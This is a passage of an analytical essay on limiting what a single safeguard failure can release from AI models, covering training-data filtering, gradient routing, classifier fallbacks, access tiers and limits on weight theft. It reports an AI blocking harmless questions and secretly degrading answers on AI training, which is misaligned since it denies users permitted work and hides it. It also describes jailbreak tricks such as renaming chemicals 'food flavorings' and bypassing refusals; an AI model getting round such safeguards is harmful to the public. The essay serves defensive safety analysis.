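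O'Brien and colleagues argue that the danger is limited, because anyone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That is convincing for these tests, in which a single summary contained the answer, but less so for a model that can search the web, compare dozens of papers and explain where a novice has gone wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a shelf of textbooks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). A filtered model with that capacity could still substantially help someone who had the books but couldn't follow them.

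Filtering should therefore protect best when the knowledge removed is rare and hard to find. If users can find the missing facts with a web search, they can replace most of what the model lost.

### Confining a topic to a part that developers can delete

Filtering also depends on labelling documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that labelling is expensive at scale and that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of missed text might teach them a dangerous ability.

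Suppose a training set has 400 million documents, one in a thousand is dangerous, and the filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones. It still misses 4,000. A 6.9-billion-weight model would probably learn little from so few, since it withstood retraining on six times as many. A model several hundred times larger might learn a good deal from them.

Gradient routing lets the model read the dangerous text but controls where it stores what it learns. In ordinary training, the computer works out for every weight how a small change would affect the model's error. This is the gradient, and each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing adds a mask:

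new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask is 1 for weights that may learn from a given piece of text and 0 for the rest. When the text concerns the restricted topic, only a reserved part of the network may learn from it. After training, the developer deletes that part, which should remove most of the model's knowledge of the topic.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports a trial on a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers chose 20 words or word fragments related to virology, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those units and retrained the model on virology text to see whether the ability returned.

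The researchers measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts the next word badly. Even after the retraining, loss was 0.182 higher than before on weapons-related biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary educational text. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next word about 17 percent less probability on the biology text and 3 percent less on the educational text. The researchers concluded that the damage extended beyond the 20 chosen words.

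The difference between the two kinds of text is clear, but a model that predicts biology text 17 percent less well still has knowledge of biology. The word list was also crude because it included "cell", "gene" and "tumor", and a model without those would lack a good part of medicine.

*Beyond Data Filtering* tests an improved version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking. The researchers used it to remove one of two languages from a model trained on artificial text, and to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method gave a better balance between removing the target material and keeping the rest than either filtering or the older version of gradient routing.

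This may be because the reserved part becomes good at the topic early in training. It can then already predict most of an unlabelled passage on the same topic, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it. Filtering lacks this protection, because any document the filter misses trains the whole model.

Both experiments were much simpler than training a commercial model, and a developer would have to choose the restricted topics before training began. But a developer who used this method could publish a copy of the model without the reserved part and keep the full model on its own servers, perhaps switching on the reserved part only for verified users.

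### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI deliberately removed some hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it trained K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as this training grew. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained the same way but with nothing removed.

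The comparison used Moonshot's own test of exploit writing. Antipov (2026) describes the tasks in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a Russian report on the release. They reproduce real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. To pass, it has to run code of its choice inside an isolated copy and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It gets three tries and no strict time limit.

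Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The additional training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removals took back 9.5 of them. About five-sixths of the gain remained.

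Even the 9.5-point drop may be less reliable than it looks. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores would also fit a test of 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the result somewhat more reliable.

An attacker could also make up much of the loss by trying again. If all the tasks were equally hard and the tries independent, a success rate of 81 percent within three tries would mean about 43 percent on each try, and a fourth try would raise the total to 89 percent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra tries would help less than that, but they are easy to make on a private copy.

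None of these figures measures how often the model would succeed against a real target, where nobody provides a hint. Moonshot's tasks also seem easier than ExploitBench's, since K3 completely solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run code of its choice in ExploitBench.

Moonshot did not intend to remove the skill entirely. It said publicly that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and according to Maier, it also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro came out just below DeepSeek's model, which it would have overtaken without the removals. Moonshot may have stopped filtering once K3.1 Pro fell below DeepSeek's model, so the result doesn't show how much skill a more determined developer could remove.

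### Missing facts and missing skill

Filtering worked much better in the biology experiment than in Moonshot's model. Differences in model size and in the thoroughness of the filters may explain part of the gap. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, which could already write some exploits, and filtering later data could not remove that ability.

A more basic reason is probably that the two tests measure different things. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, such as which mutations researchers observed when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Only a small share of documents contain such a fact, and a model can't work it out from general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such knowledge because it is precise and comes from few sources.

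Writing an exploit also requires some specialised facts, but most of the work is reading unfamiliar code, noticing where it goes wrong, and testing one idea after another. Programmers do the same when they fix a bug. According to Antipov, Moonshot thinks that better programming, bug-finding and persistence on long tasks improve a model's hacking even if nobody trains it to hack. To remove all of these skills, a developer would have to remove the coding ability that customers pay for.

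Biological weapons work, too, takes more than facts. Someone has to plan experiments, interpret failures and adapt a method to the equipment at hand, and a model that is good at science in general could help with all of these. A model that scores low on WMDP-Bio therefore lacks certain knowledge but could still help someone who found that knowledge elsewhere.

Filtering also works poorly for controlling behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. Even after safety training, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. A model may need to be trained on abusive language to recognise and avoid it, but it can refuse to help alter a virus without knowing how.

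### Can retraining restore what Moonshot removed?

Antipov wrote in October that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the hacking skill. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and no public test since appears to have answered the question. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model refuses almost all direct requests for help with attacks but complies with nearly all of them after a simple bypass. They tested the model's refusals, and an attacker who gets past those can use whatever skill Moonshot left in place.

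There are reasons to expect retraining to work better here than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. Software companies publish details of thousands of vulnerabilities, so examples are easy to find. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, which lets a model learn by trial and error without expert teachers. In biology, the equivalent check needs a laboratory and may take weeks. A model that already solves 81 percent of the tasks also has little left to relearn.

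The main obstacle to retraining the model is its size. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the model as the same size as K3, and training a model that large takes far more hardware than running it. A criminal group would probably find this too expensive, but a government or a large company would not, and either could share the retrained model.

A useful test would retrain both the released model and an earlier one, such as Kimi K3, on the same security material and compare how fast they improve. If the released model regained the 9.5 points within a few hundred steps, the removals would have achieved very little. Moonshot could run the best version of this test because it also has the unfiltered model for comparison.

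### Who else loses the knowledge

When a developer removes knowledge from a model, honest users lose it too. WMDP-Bio includes questions about viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. An attacker might want to know which vectors work best, but so would a doctor developing a gene therapy. O'Brien and colleagues used the existing test as their definition of dangerous, so they didn't have to decide which knowledge counts as dangerous, but a company selling a model to hospitals would have to.

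Their filter discarded more than 8 percent of all documents. They acknowledge that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect, though they expect better classifiers to discard fewer documents unnecessarily. A specialist could also fill some gaps by giving the model the relevant papers, since filtered models use supplied facts well, but that same ability weakens filtering as a safeguard.

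In computer security, defenders need nearly the same skills as attackers. According to Baptista, Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old systems that otherwise receive little attention. But the company had reason to be careful, because a week earlier China had proposed export controls that would ban some AI tools for making malware and restrict those that search for vulnerabilities.

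Removal is easier to justify for dangerous biology than for hacking. Relatively few people need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and those who do can work with a restricted model or the original papers. Millions of people who write software benefit from a model that finds their mistakes. The experiments so far suggest that removal also works better in biology, but nobody has published a test like *Deep Ignorance* on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering dangerous material from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison that Moonshot published. The most informative version would test biology and include retraining.

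## Which access designs cap what one failure can release?

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability in a model can still choose how much of it to put behind any one barrier. Seven designs are in use or under discussion, nearly all for models that run on the developer's own servers. They differ in what an attacker could reach if the main barrier failed.

| Design | Main barrier | What one failure opens | What stays out of reach |
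|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with a weaker fallback | Classifier | The strong model, on every topic where the attack works | Topics where the attack doesn't work |
| Separate, weaker model for the public | The weaker model's own safeguards | Everything the weaker model can do | The strong model |
| Tiers for verified users | Login and vetting | The topics that tier unlocks | Topics still blocked in that tier |
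| Modules switched on by credential | Credential check | One module's subject | The other modules |
| Usage quotas | Limit on answers per account | As many answers as the attacker has accounts for | Nothing, given enough accounts |
| Staged release | Safeguards at the current stage | The whole ability, but only for people admitted so far | The ability, for everyone not yet admitted |
| Outflow limits | Cap on data leaving the servers that hold the weights | A full copy of the model | Nothing |

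### Falling back to a weaker model

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. By August, flagged biology requests went to a newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could.

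The weaker model limits the damage only if the classifier flags the request. If the classifier misses it, Fable 5 answers at full strength and the fallback plays no part. The help an attacker can expect is

*m* × help from the strong model + (1 − *m*) × help from the weak model

where *m* is the chance that the classifier misses the request. If the system refused flagged requests outright, the second term would be zero, so a fallback actually gives an attacker slightly more than a refusal would. This hardly matters for Fable 5, because anyone can put the same question to Opus 4.8 directly, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

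The fallback mainly helps honest users. Someone whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a good answer instead of none, so the developer can reasonably block many more requests, which lowers *m*.

The evidence on *m* for Fable 5 is encouraging but incomplete. Fable 5 made no progress on several sets of hacking tasks that Anthropic ran with the fallback turned off, but nobody in those runs tried to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent harmful requests in single messages, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. New techniques are a harder test, because a developer can train a classifier on the public ones. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

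### A separate model for the public

Before June 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered weaker models instead. Jailbreaking those models could not release Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because they didn't have it. This limit works even if nobody notices the attack. It is the closest AI counterpart to putting less drug in each tablet.

Giving the public a separate, weaker model doesn't stop outsiders from getting into the strong one, as happened with Mythos Preview. It also denies the public the better model even for harmless uses. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed about as well as Mythos 5. A weaker model would have made all of those sessions worse to prevent misuse in the rest, most of which were probably harmless too.

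### Tiers for verified users

Tiers let a developer remove some safeguards for people it has checked. Glasswing partners got a version without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned another for biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. A thief with a biologist's login would get help with biological viruses but not with hacking. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for the latest Mythos model through separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

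How much one failure can release depends on how narrowly the developer limits each access tier. Someone who steals an account with access to every capability gets all of them. Vetting customers makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce what a stolen account can release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company checks whether an organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and has good information security. The company also pays outside firms to watch for leaked login keys.

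These tiers share one model and are separated only by the safeguards around it, so someone who stole the weights would get every tier's abilities at once.

### Modules switched on by credential

A module could extend the division into the model itself. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from the problem that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. An attacker can also break a dangerous question into several ordinary ones, for example by asking which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise instead of how to make the virus evade the immune system. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell the attacker from a vaccine researcher who asks the same thing, so it has to block both or answer both.

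Wybitul proposes a system that would sort each answer into a risk category and release it only if the user had the right credentials. A first version would need just two categories. Everyday questions would require no verification, while questions about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require confirmation from the user's institution.

The more ambitious part uses gradient routing, the training method that confines a topic to one part of a network. A small virology module would learn the specialist material, and a gate would learn to open whenever a question needed it. A mechanism outside the model would monitor the gate and block the answer if it opened for a user without virology credentials. The model would have to open the gate to use its specialist knowledge, so an attacker could not easily get it while keeping the gate shut. A separate classifier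 lacks this advantage because it may be too weak to decode a disguised answer that the main model can produce.

If the credential check failed, an attacker would get access to the virology module but no others. However, if some virology knowledge had leaked into the rest of the network during training, the model could use it even with the gate closed. Serving unverified users from a copy without the module would set a firmer limit, because there would be no gate to bypass. Wybitul calls the gated design theoretical, and nobody has shown that either version works in a large model.

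### Four compartments instead of one

Tiers and modules both split a capability into compartments. A simple calculation shows when that helps.

Suppose a developer keeps a capability behind one barrier, which has a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year. A failure releases the whole capability. The developer then splits the capability into four equal parts, each behind its own barrier with the same probability of failing.

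| | One barrier | Four barriers, independent failures | Four barriers, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share released | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that everything comes out | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Chance that something comes out | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm if harm grows with the square of the share | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm if any one part is enough | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.1 |

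Harm here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the harm from releasing everything.

Splitting a capability into four equal parts, each behind its own barrier with a 0.1 chance of failing, leaves the expected share released at 4 × ¼ × 0.1 = 0.1, the same as with a single barrier. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of full release falls from 0.1 to 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, but the chance of at least one failure rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

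The fourth row assumes that releasing half the capability does a quarter of the harm. The expected harm then comes from adding up the possible outcomes:

| Parts released | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2916 | 1/16 | 0.0182 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 1/4 | 0.0122 |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 9/16 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 0.0325 |

For *n* compartments that each fail independently with probability *p*, the total is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If *p* is 0.1, ten compartments would reduce the total to 0.019, but no number of compartments could reduce it below 0.01, so most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. Using ten compartments would also raise the chance of at least one release to 0.65.

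Whether splitting a capability helps depends on how many parts an attacker needs. If any one of the four is enough, the chance of harm rises from 0.1 to 0.34. If the attacker needs at least two, it falls to 0.052, and if all four, to 0.0001. A developer should therefore try to split a capability so that no single part is dangerous alone. Splitting it by stage of attack might work, because someone who can break into a network but can't move through it may do little damage. In its draft scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic treats a broad technique as more serious partly because it is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

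Current access tiers divide AI capabilities by subject. Separating biology from cybersecurity makes it less likely that one stolen login releases both, but it doesn't strengthen the barrier around either. An attacker who wants only one still has to defeat only one barrier. For example, someone making a biological weapon doesn't need hacking capabilities.

The common-cause column shows the AI equivalent of a capsule whose pellets all dissolve in the same drink. One universal jailbreak might work on every compartment, or all the credential checks might rely on the same login system. Even an unlikely common cause removes most of the protection against full release. Suppose that one event defeats all four barriers with probability 0.02, and that separate faults raise each barrier's total failure probability to 0.1. The chance of full release is then about 0.02, roughly 200 times as high as with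 independent failures. The expected harm under the square rule is 0.045, still less than half the expected harm with a single barrier.

### Stacked safeguards

Compartments limit how much one failure releases. Stacked safeguards make release less likely because an attacker has to get past several barriers to reach the same capability.

Two safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent. Together they will miss one in twenty if the second misses half of what the first misses, and one in ten if both miss the same attacks. In every case, an attack that gets through releases the full capability.

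A developer can combine splitting with stacking. If each of the four compartments had two independent safeguards, each compartment would fail with probability 0.01, and the chance of any release would drop from 0.34 to 0.04. Stacking offsets the main drawback of splitting, provided the safeguards do fail independently.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the mistakes of three classifiers overlap. Two were separate language models that read the conversation. The third was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activations as it writes its answer. The team ran all three on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The scores of the probe and the larger language model were less closely correlated than those of the two language models.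 Combining the probe with the larger language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, although the probe takes almost no compute to run.

The result suggests that developers should choose safeguards that work on different information. These three are only partly independent, because they all learned from the same examples and another classifier supplied the labels for training the probe. A kind of attack missing from those examples could get past all three.

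Some pairs of classifiers let an attack through if either one misses it. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier for a second check. An attacker has to beat only one of the two stages, rather than both as in a stack. If each stage caught 90 percent of attacks independently, the system would catch 81 percent, fewer than either stage alone. To avoid this, the developer has to make the first stage very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues had the probe send on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system then refused fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges.

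### Quotas and staged release

When a safeguard has failed, a quota limits how much an attacker can get before the developer notices:

answers obtained ≈ accounts × daily limit × days until the developer cuts them off

Outsiders reportedly kept their access to Mythos Preview for at least 16 days. A limit of 50 answers a day would have capped one account at 800 answers over those 16 days, or at 50 if the developer had closed the account after one day.

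Anthropic expected in 2025 that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a quota of even 50 answers might be too high. A useful quota would therefore apply only to sensitive topics, and verified researchers would need a higher one. Quotas can't stop an attacker who needs only one answer, such as a working exploit, or who can open hundreds of accounts.

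Quotas on failed attempts may be more useful, because finding a jailbreak usually takes many tries. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. If a developer closed each account after 100 suspicious attempts, a search of that length would use up nearly 2,000 accounts. Real attackers learn from each failure, so they might need fewer tries, but they would have to keep finding new identities.

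Charging for failed attempts is a weaker deterrent. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable 5.1* says the company bills for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 198,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,980, which would discourage a hobbyist but not a criminal group.

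Staged release limits the number of people who have access when a weakness appears. If one user in 100,000 would try to misuse the model, a first stage with 1,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person, while a general release to 10 million people would include about 100. However, a small, cooperative group may never try the attack that works.

A developer can also allow requests about a subject in stages. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that people could start using it for other work right away. In August, Anthropic began to allow everyday health questions, educational questions and more clinical work, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. If the change had gone badly, Anthropic could have restored the old classifier.

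### Limits on data leaving the servers

Anyone who steals the weights can bypass every design that depends on the developer's servers. One defence is to cap how much data can leave the machines that store the weights. This relies on a model being far larger than its answers. A model as large as Kimi K3 fills about 2.8 terabytes, while a long written answer fills a few kilobytes.

If a thief could send out 10 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, copying the whole model would take 280 days. Storing the model's numbers less precisely might halve that time. The copy is of little use until it is nearly complete, because a network needs all of its layers to produce an answer. A slow theft detected in time is therefore much less dangerous than a slow leak of answers.

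The cap on outgoing data has to apply to individual machines or small groups of them. A service that sends out a billion 5-kilobyte answers each day has 5 terabytes of normal traffic, which is enough to hide the theft of a whole model in less than a day. No developer appears to have published figures on how well such limits work. They also do nothing against distillation, which uses the answers the service normally sends out. They don't stop an employee from leaving with a disk, or a thief who gets a full copy from sharing it.

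### Detecting a breach and ending it

Quotas and outflow limits mainly give the developer time to respond, so their value depends on how quickly it does. The developer can revoke a stolen login within seconds of learning of the theft, but repairing a safeguard against a new jailbreak takes longer.

Anthropic tested a faster way to make this repair. It had language models write many variations on known jailbreaks, then trained a new classifier on them. For the test, it split about 16,000 prompts from people attacking an earlier system into two halves by date. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days. Developing a fix for a fundamentally new kind of attack could take weeks or months.

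The faster repair also made the classifier block more harmless requests. On one set of biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

Developers can start fixing a jailbreak only after someone finds it. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. With Fable 5, it began keeping all business traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It has also announced a team to monitor incoming jailbreak reports around the clock, according to its account of the model's return.

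In 2025 Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast left out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. Such short periods of access would seriously hinder someone who needs advice each time an experiment fails, but they would be less of an obstacle to someone who saved up questions and asked them all on the day a jailbreak worked. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without further help, though it thought this less likely.

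### The cost of the classifiers

Classifiers use computing power and block some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. According to Anthropic, the version in use by early 2026 needed only about 1 percent more computing power and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

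Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In that comparison, a serious weakness meant an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
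| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 | 2 |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 | 5 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 | 1 |

The previous generation of classifiers checked questions and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Checking the question and answer together exposed the trick but cost 50% more. Later designs saved money by using the expensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic.

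The savings are convincingly large, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, so finding only one in the last system could easily be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,700 hours of these tests, whereas experts working outside the main programme found some for the third.

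The refusal rate stayed low partly because these classifiers cover only a narrow set of weapons topics. Fable 5's classifiers cover much of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with a wide safety margin. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the refusal rates above, because it is an upper limit and counts sessions instead of requests. Still, the company knew the wider margin would block many more harmless requests.

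Some of the blocked requests were trivial. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after the launch triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the question later worked normally. Files and web pages that the model reads can also trigger a switch, and the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

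At first, Anthropic's system gave worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced AI models, without telling them. After a backlash, the company openly switched those users to Opus 4.8 instead. Attackers who see the switch learn that a classifier has caught them, which helps them adjust their next attempt. But if the downgrade is hidden, honest users can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can do.

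### Evaluators who could not test Fable 5

The same safeguards kept independent testers from measuring what Fable 5 could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several attempts. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

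Fable 5's score could depend heavily on how refusals were counted. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 could answer the refused questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56 percent and the rank to 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second mostly reflects the classifiers' refusals.

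The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its verified evaluation because it keeps its questions secret and did not want Anthropic to store them for 30 days. This data retention helps Anthropic detect attacks, but it also prevented an independent test.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A test without safeguards estimates how much a complete failure could release. A test with them in place gives only a minimum for the possible harm, because an attacker may find a technique that the testers missed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* sets out what the two results imply together:

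| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses harmful requests | Probably host the model or publish its weights |
| Not dangerous | Complies | Possibly release it, but improve the safeguards before building a stronger model |
| Dangerous | Refuses | Possibly host it with restrictions, but keep the weights private |
| Dangerous | Complies | Not release it until the safeguards are much better |

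The paper illustrates this with four models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75 percent on questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15 percent. A test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equally risky. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but scored 45 percent on the chemistry questions, so a test of refusals alone would not have shown how much more o1 could release if its safeguards failed.

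The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with questions harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. That method doesn't work on Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked even harmless biology questions at launch. A wider safety margin makes outsiders more dependent on the developer to show them what the model can do without safeguards.

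The model without its classifiers is the relevant one for judging danger, because it is the version an attacker would reach if the classifiers failed completely. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use, which is a fair point for customers choosing a product. Anthropic has promised selected government partners early access to both its most capable models and their safeguards, which would let them test the models with and without the classifiers. Other researchers and the public would still have to rely on what those partners publish.

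Each design in this section needs its own version of the comparison. For a fallback, testers would measure the strong model without its classifiers and the weaker model under attack. For tiers, they would log in at each level and try to reach topics that should still be blocked. For modules, they would remove one and try to recover its subject from the rest of the network. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together, because separate tests locate the weak component and combined tests can reveal failures that appear only when components interact. An attack that defeats several safeguards in the combined test would be direct evidence of a common cause.

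## Where does the comparison with medicines break down?

Unlike the drug in a capsule, an AI capability isn't used up when it is released. At worst, the largest Palladone capsule could release 32 milligrams of hydromorphone into one patient, and after that it was empty and harmless. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can use it many times and share it with many other people.

### Reuse and copying

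The released fraction is a poorer guide to harm for an AI failure than for a failed tablet. It measures what each user can do after a safeguard fails, but the total harm also depends on how many people take advantage of the failure and for how long. If 1,000 people each use a jailbreak ten times a day, they collect 300,000 answers in a month, even if the jailbreak unlocks only one narrow topic. Some answers can each cause harm many times over. For example, an attacker can run one exploit against every machine that has the same flaw.

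Reuse therefore strengthens the case for capping release, most of all for open-weight models, whose developers can't cut anyone off.

A cap on a model's abilities also burdens users more than a cap on the amount of drug in a tablet. A patient given a smaller tablet has to take an extra dose a day, but if a developer leaves an ability out of a model, every honest user goes without it whenever they need it.

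### Attackers search for weaknesses

Alcohol reaches a capsule by accident, but attackers deliberately search for prompts that get past an AI safeguard. If one capsule in 100,000 fails, ten million capsules will produce about 100 failures, and the manufacturer can weigh that number against the benefits. If one attack prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard, someone who tries 200,000 different prompts has about an 86 percent chance of finding one that works. They can then reuse it, so the low average failure rate no longer predicts how often the safeguard will fail.

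People also defeat controlled-release medicines on purpose, by crushing opioid tablets or soaking them in alcohol, and they share the methods that work. But each success releases only the drug in one tablet, and they need another tablet to do it again.

Attackers' ability to search for weaknesses also makes compartments less reliable. The weakness that Palladone's pellets shared was accidental, but an attacker would deliberately look for a shared weakness, because opening every compartment with one attack takes less work than breaking into each separately. Developers should therefore distrust any estimate that assumes the compartments fail independently. This is a reason to leave a dangerous ability out rather than divide it up.

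Defenders can also search for jailbreaks. Anthropic invites security researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. Anthropic can then fix the weakness on its servers, which protects every user. This makes a cap less urgent for a hosted model, provided that these researchers find the serious weaknesses before attackers do.

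### Capability has no milligrams

A pharmacist can weigh the drug in a tablet, but AI developers have no agreed unit for the capability in a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as one possible measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and researchers often express the same thing as pretraining loss. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

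Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training, not what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, Kaplan compared two pairs of OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

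Kaplan also warned that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Even honest figures are hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models have the same total loss of 120 on a passage, but one splits it into 80 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0.

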